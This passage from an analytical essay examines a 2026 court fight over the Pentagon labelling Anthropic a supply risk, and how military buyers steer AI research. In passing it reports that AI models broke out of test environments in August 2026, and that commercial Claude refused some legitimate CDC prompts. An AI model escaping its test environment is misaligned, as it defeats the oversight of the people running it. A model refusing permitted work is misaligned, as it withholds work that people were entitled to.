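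On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in a case under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The law covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority said that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were no defence. Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model, but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

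The majority also disagreed with the California judge about the motive. It thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy. The same court had already given the refusal as the cause in an April order (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

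The majority's worry about unpredictability does not justify singling out Anthropic, because it applies to every large language model the Pentagon could buy instead. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic stood out because it had written down its limits and would not delete them.

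On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive. The designation stands in the meantime.

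### More than a customer

If the Pentagon had been an ordinary customer, it could only have responded to terms it disliked by taking its money elsewhere, which would have cost Anthropic an agreement worth at most $200 million. Hegseth's order to contractors threatened far more, because large companies that use Claude for accounting or programming often also sell to the military. The Pentagon's share of AI spending therefore understates its power over an AI company, because that power also comes from government authority and the size of the whole defence budget.

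The courts disagreed about how much damage this could do. The California judge found that the government's actions threatened to cripple Anthropic. In April the Washington judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, and described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic did not give in, and within weeks federal agencies were arranging to use Mythos. A university laboratory that lost its ARPA contract in 1965 could hardly have held out in the same way.

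Roberts could make reluctant professors join the ARPANET by refusing to buy them new computers, so IPTO never had to threaten anyone with a law aimed at saboteurs. Hegseth had much less to withhold from a company with its own computers and other customers, which may be why he turned to legal powers.

### What companies sell and what they research

Allowing "any lawful use" need not change an AI system. The usage policy for Claude Gov was only a promise in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the department typed into the model. If Anthropic had deleted the two restrictions, the department would have had the same software. This evidence suggests the dispute was about the terms on which a company sells its product, not the research behind it.

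Companies also set limits when they train a model, and a contract cannot remove those. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. Government customers had a similar reason to want Claude Gov. Suppose a contract lets an intelligence analyst ask how a nerve agent spreads through a building, but the model was trained never to discuss nerve agents. The analyst won't get an answer until somebody trains a different model or adjusts how the existing one behaves.

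This gives a buyer a way to influence a company's technical work. Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude the way companies update ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement. Teaching a model to refuse one customer's request and grant another's also draws on alignment research. But Edwards's thesis needs evidence of a military buyer changing a company's general models, and Claude Gov doesn't provide it because it is a separate product for government users.

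The appeals court's reasoning could make such cases more likely. If training counts as a way to "manipulate" a product, then what a company trains its models to refuse becomes a reason to exclude it from military work. A cautious company might train its models to refuse less, or leave more of those decisions to the customer. This is only a prediction. The ruling is a few months old, the full court may replace it, and companies rarely explain why they trained a model as they did.

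The department can also steer AI through testing. Before it uses a new version of Claude, officials and cloud computing companies try the model on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run these tests but responds to the department's feedback. Private tests of one company's product are unlikely to change a whole field as DARPA's public speech contests did. A Senate bill of October 2026 would, if passed, add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

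There are also signs that companies adjust their safety work to keep government business. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026, after AI models had broken out of test environments, companies were pitching safety ideas to the White House to protect their federal contracts. The measures are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies started new research or offered what they already had.

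The Pentagon can also steer AI by choosing among companies, even if it changes none of them. IPTO's choice of AI groups in the 1960s decided which approaches most students would learn. Hegseth was making much the same kind of choice when he told Amodei that other suppliers had no such concerns, and soldiers will now learn to work with the models of companies that accepted his terms. The effect on the field should be smaller than IPTO's, because the company he rejected can still train models and hire researchers with money from other sources.

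Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that nobody has yet made a model reliable enough to decide whom to kill. If the Pentagon paid a company to solve that problem, and the company changed its general models to do it, military money would be steering AI research much as Edwards described. "Any lawful use" lets the department use the model as it is for that job, without requiring the company to change it.
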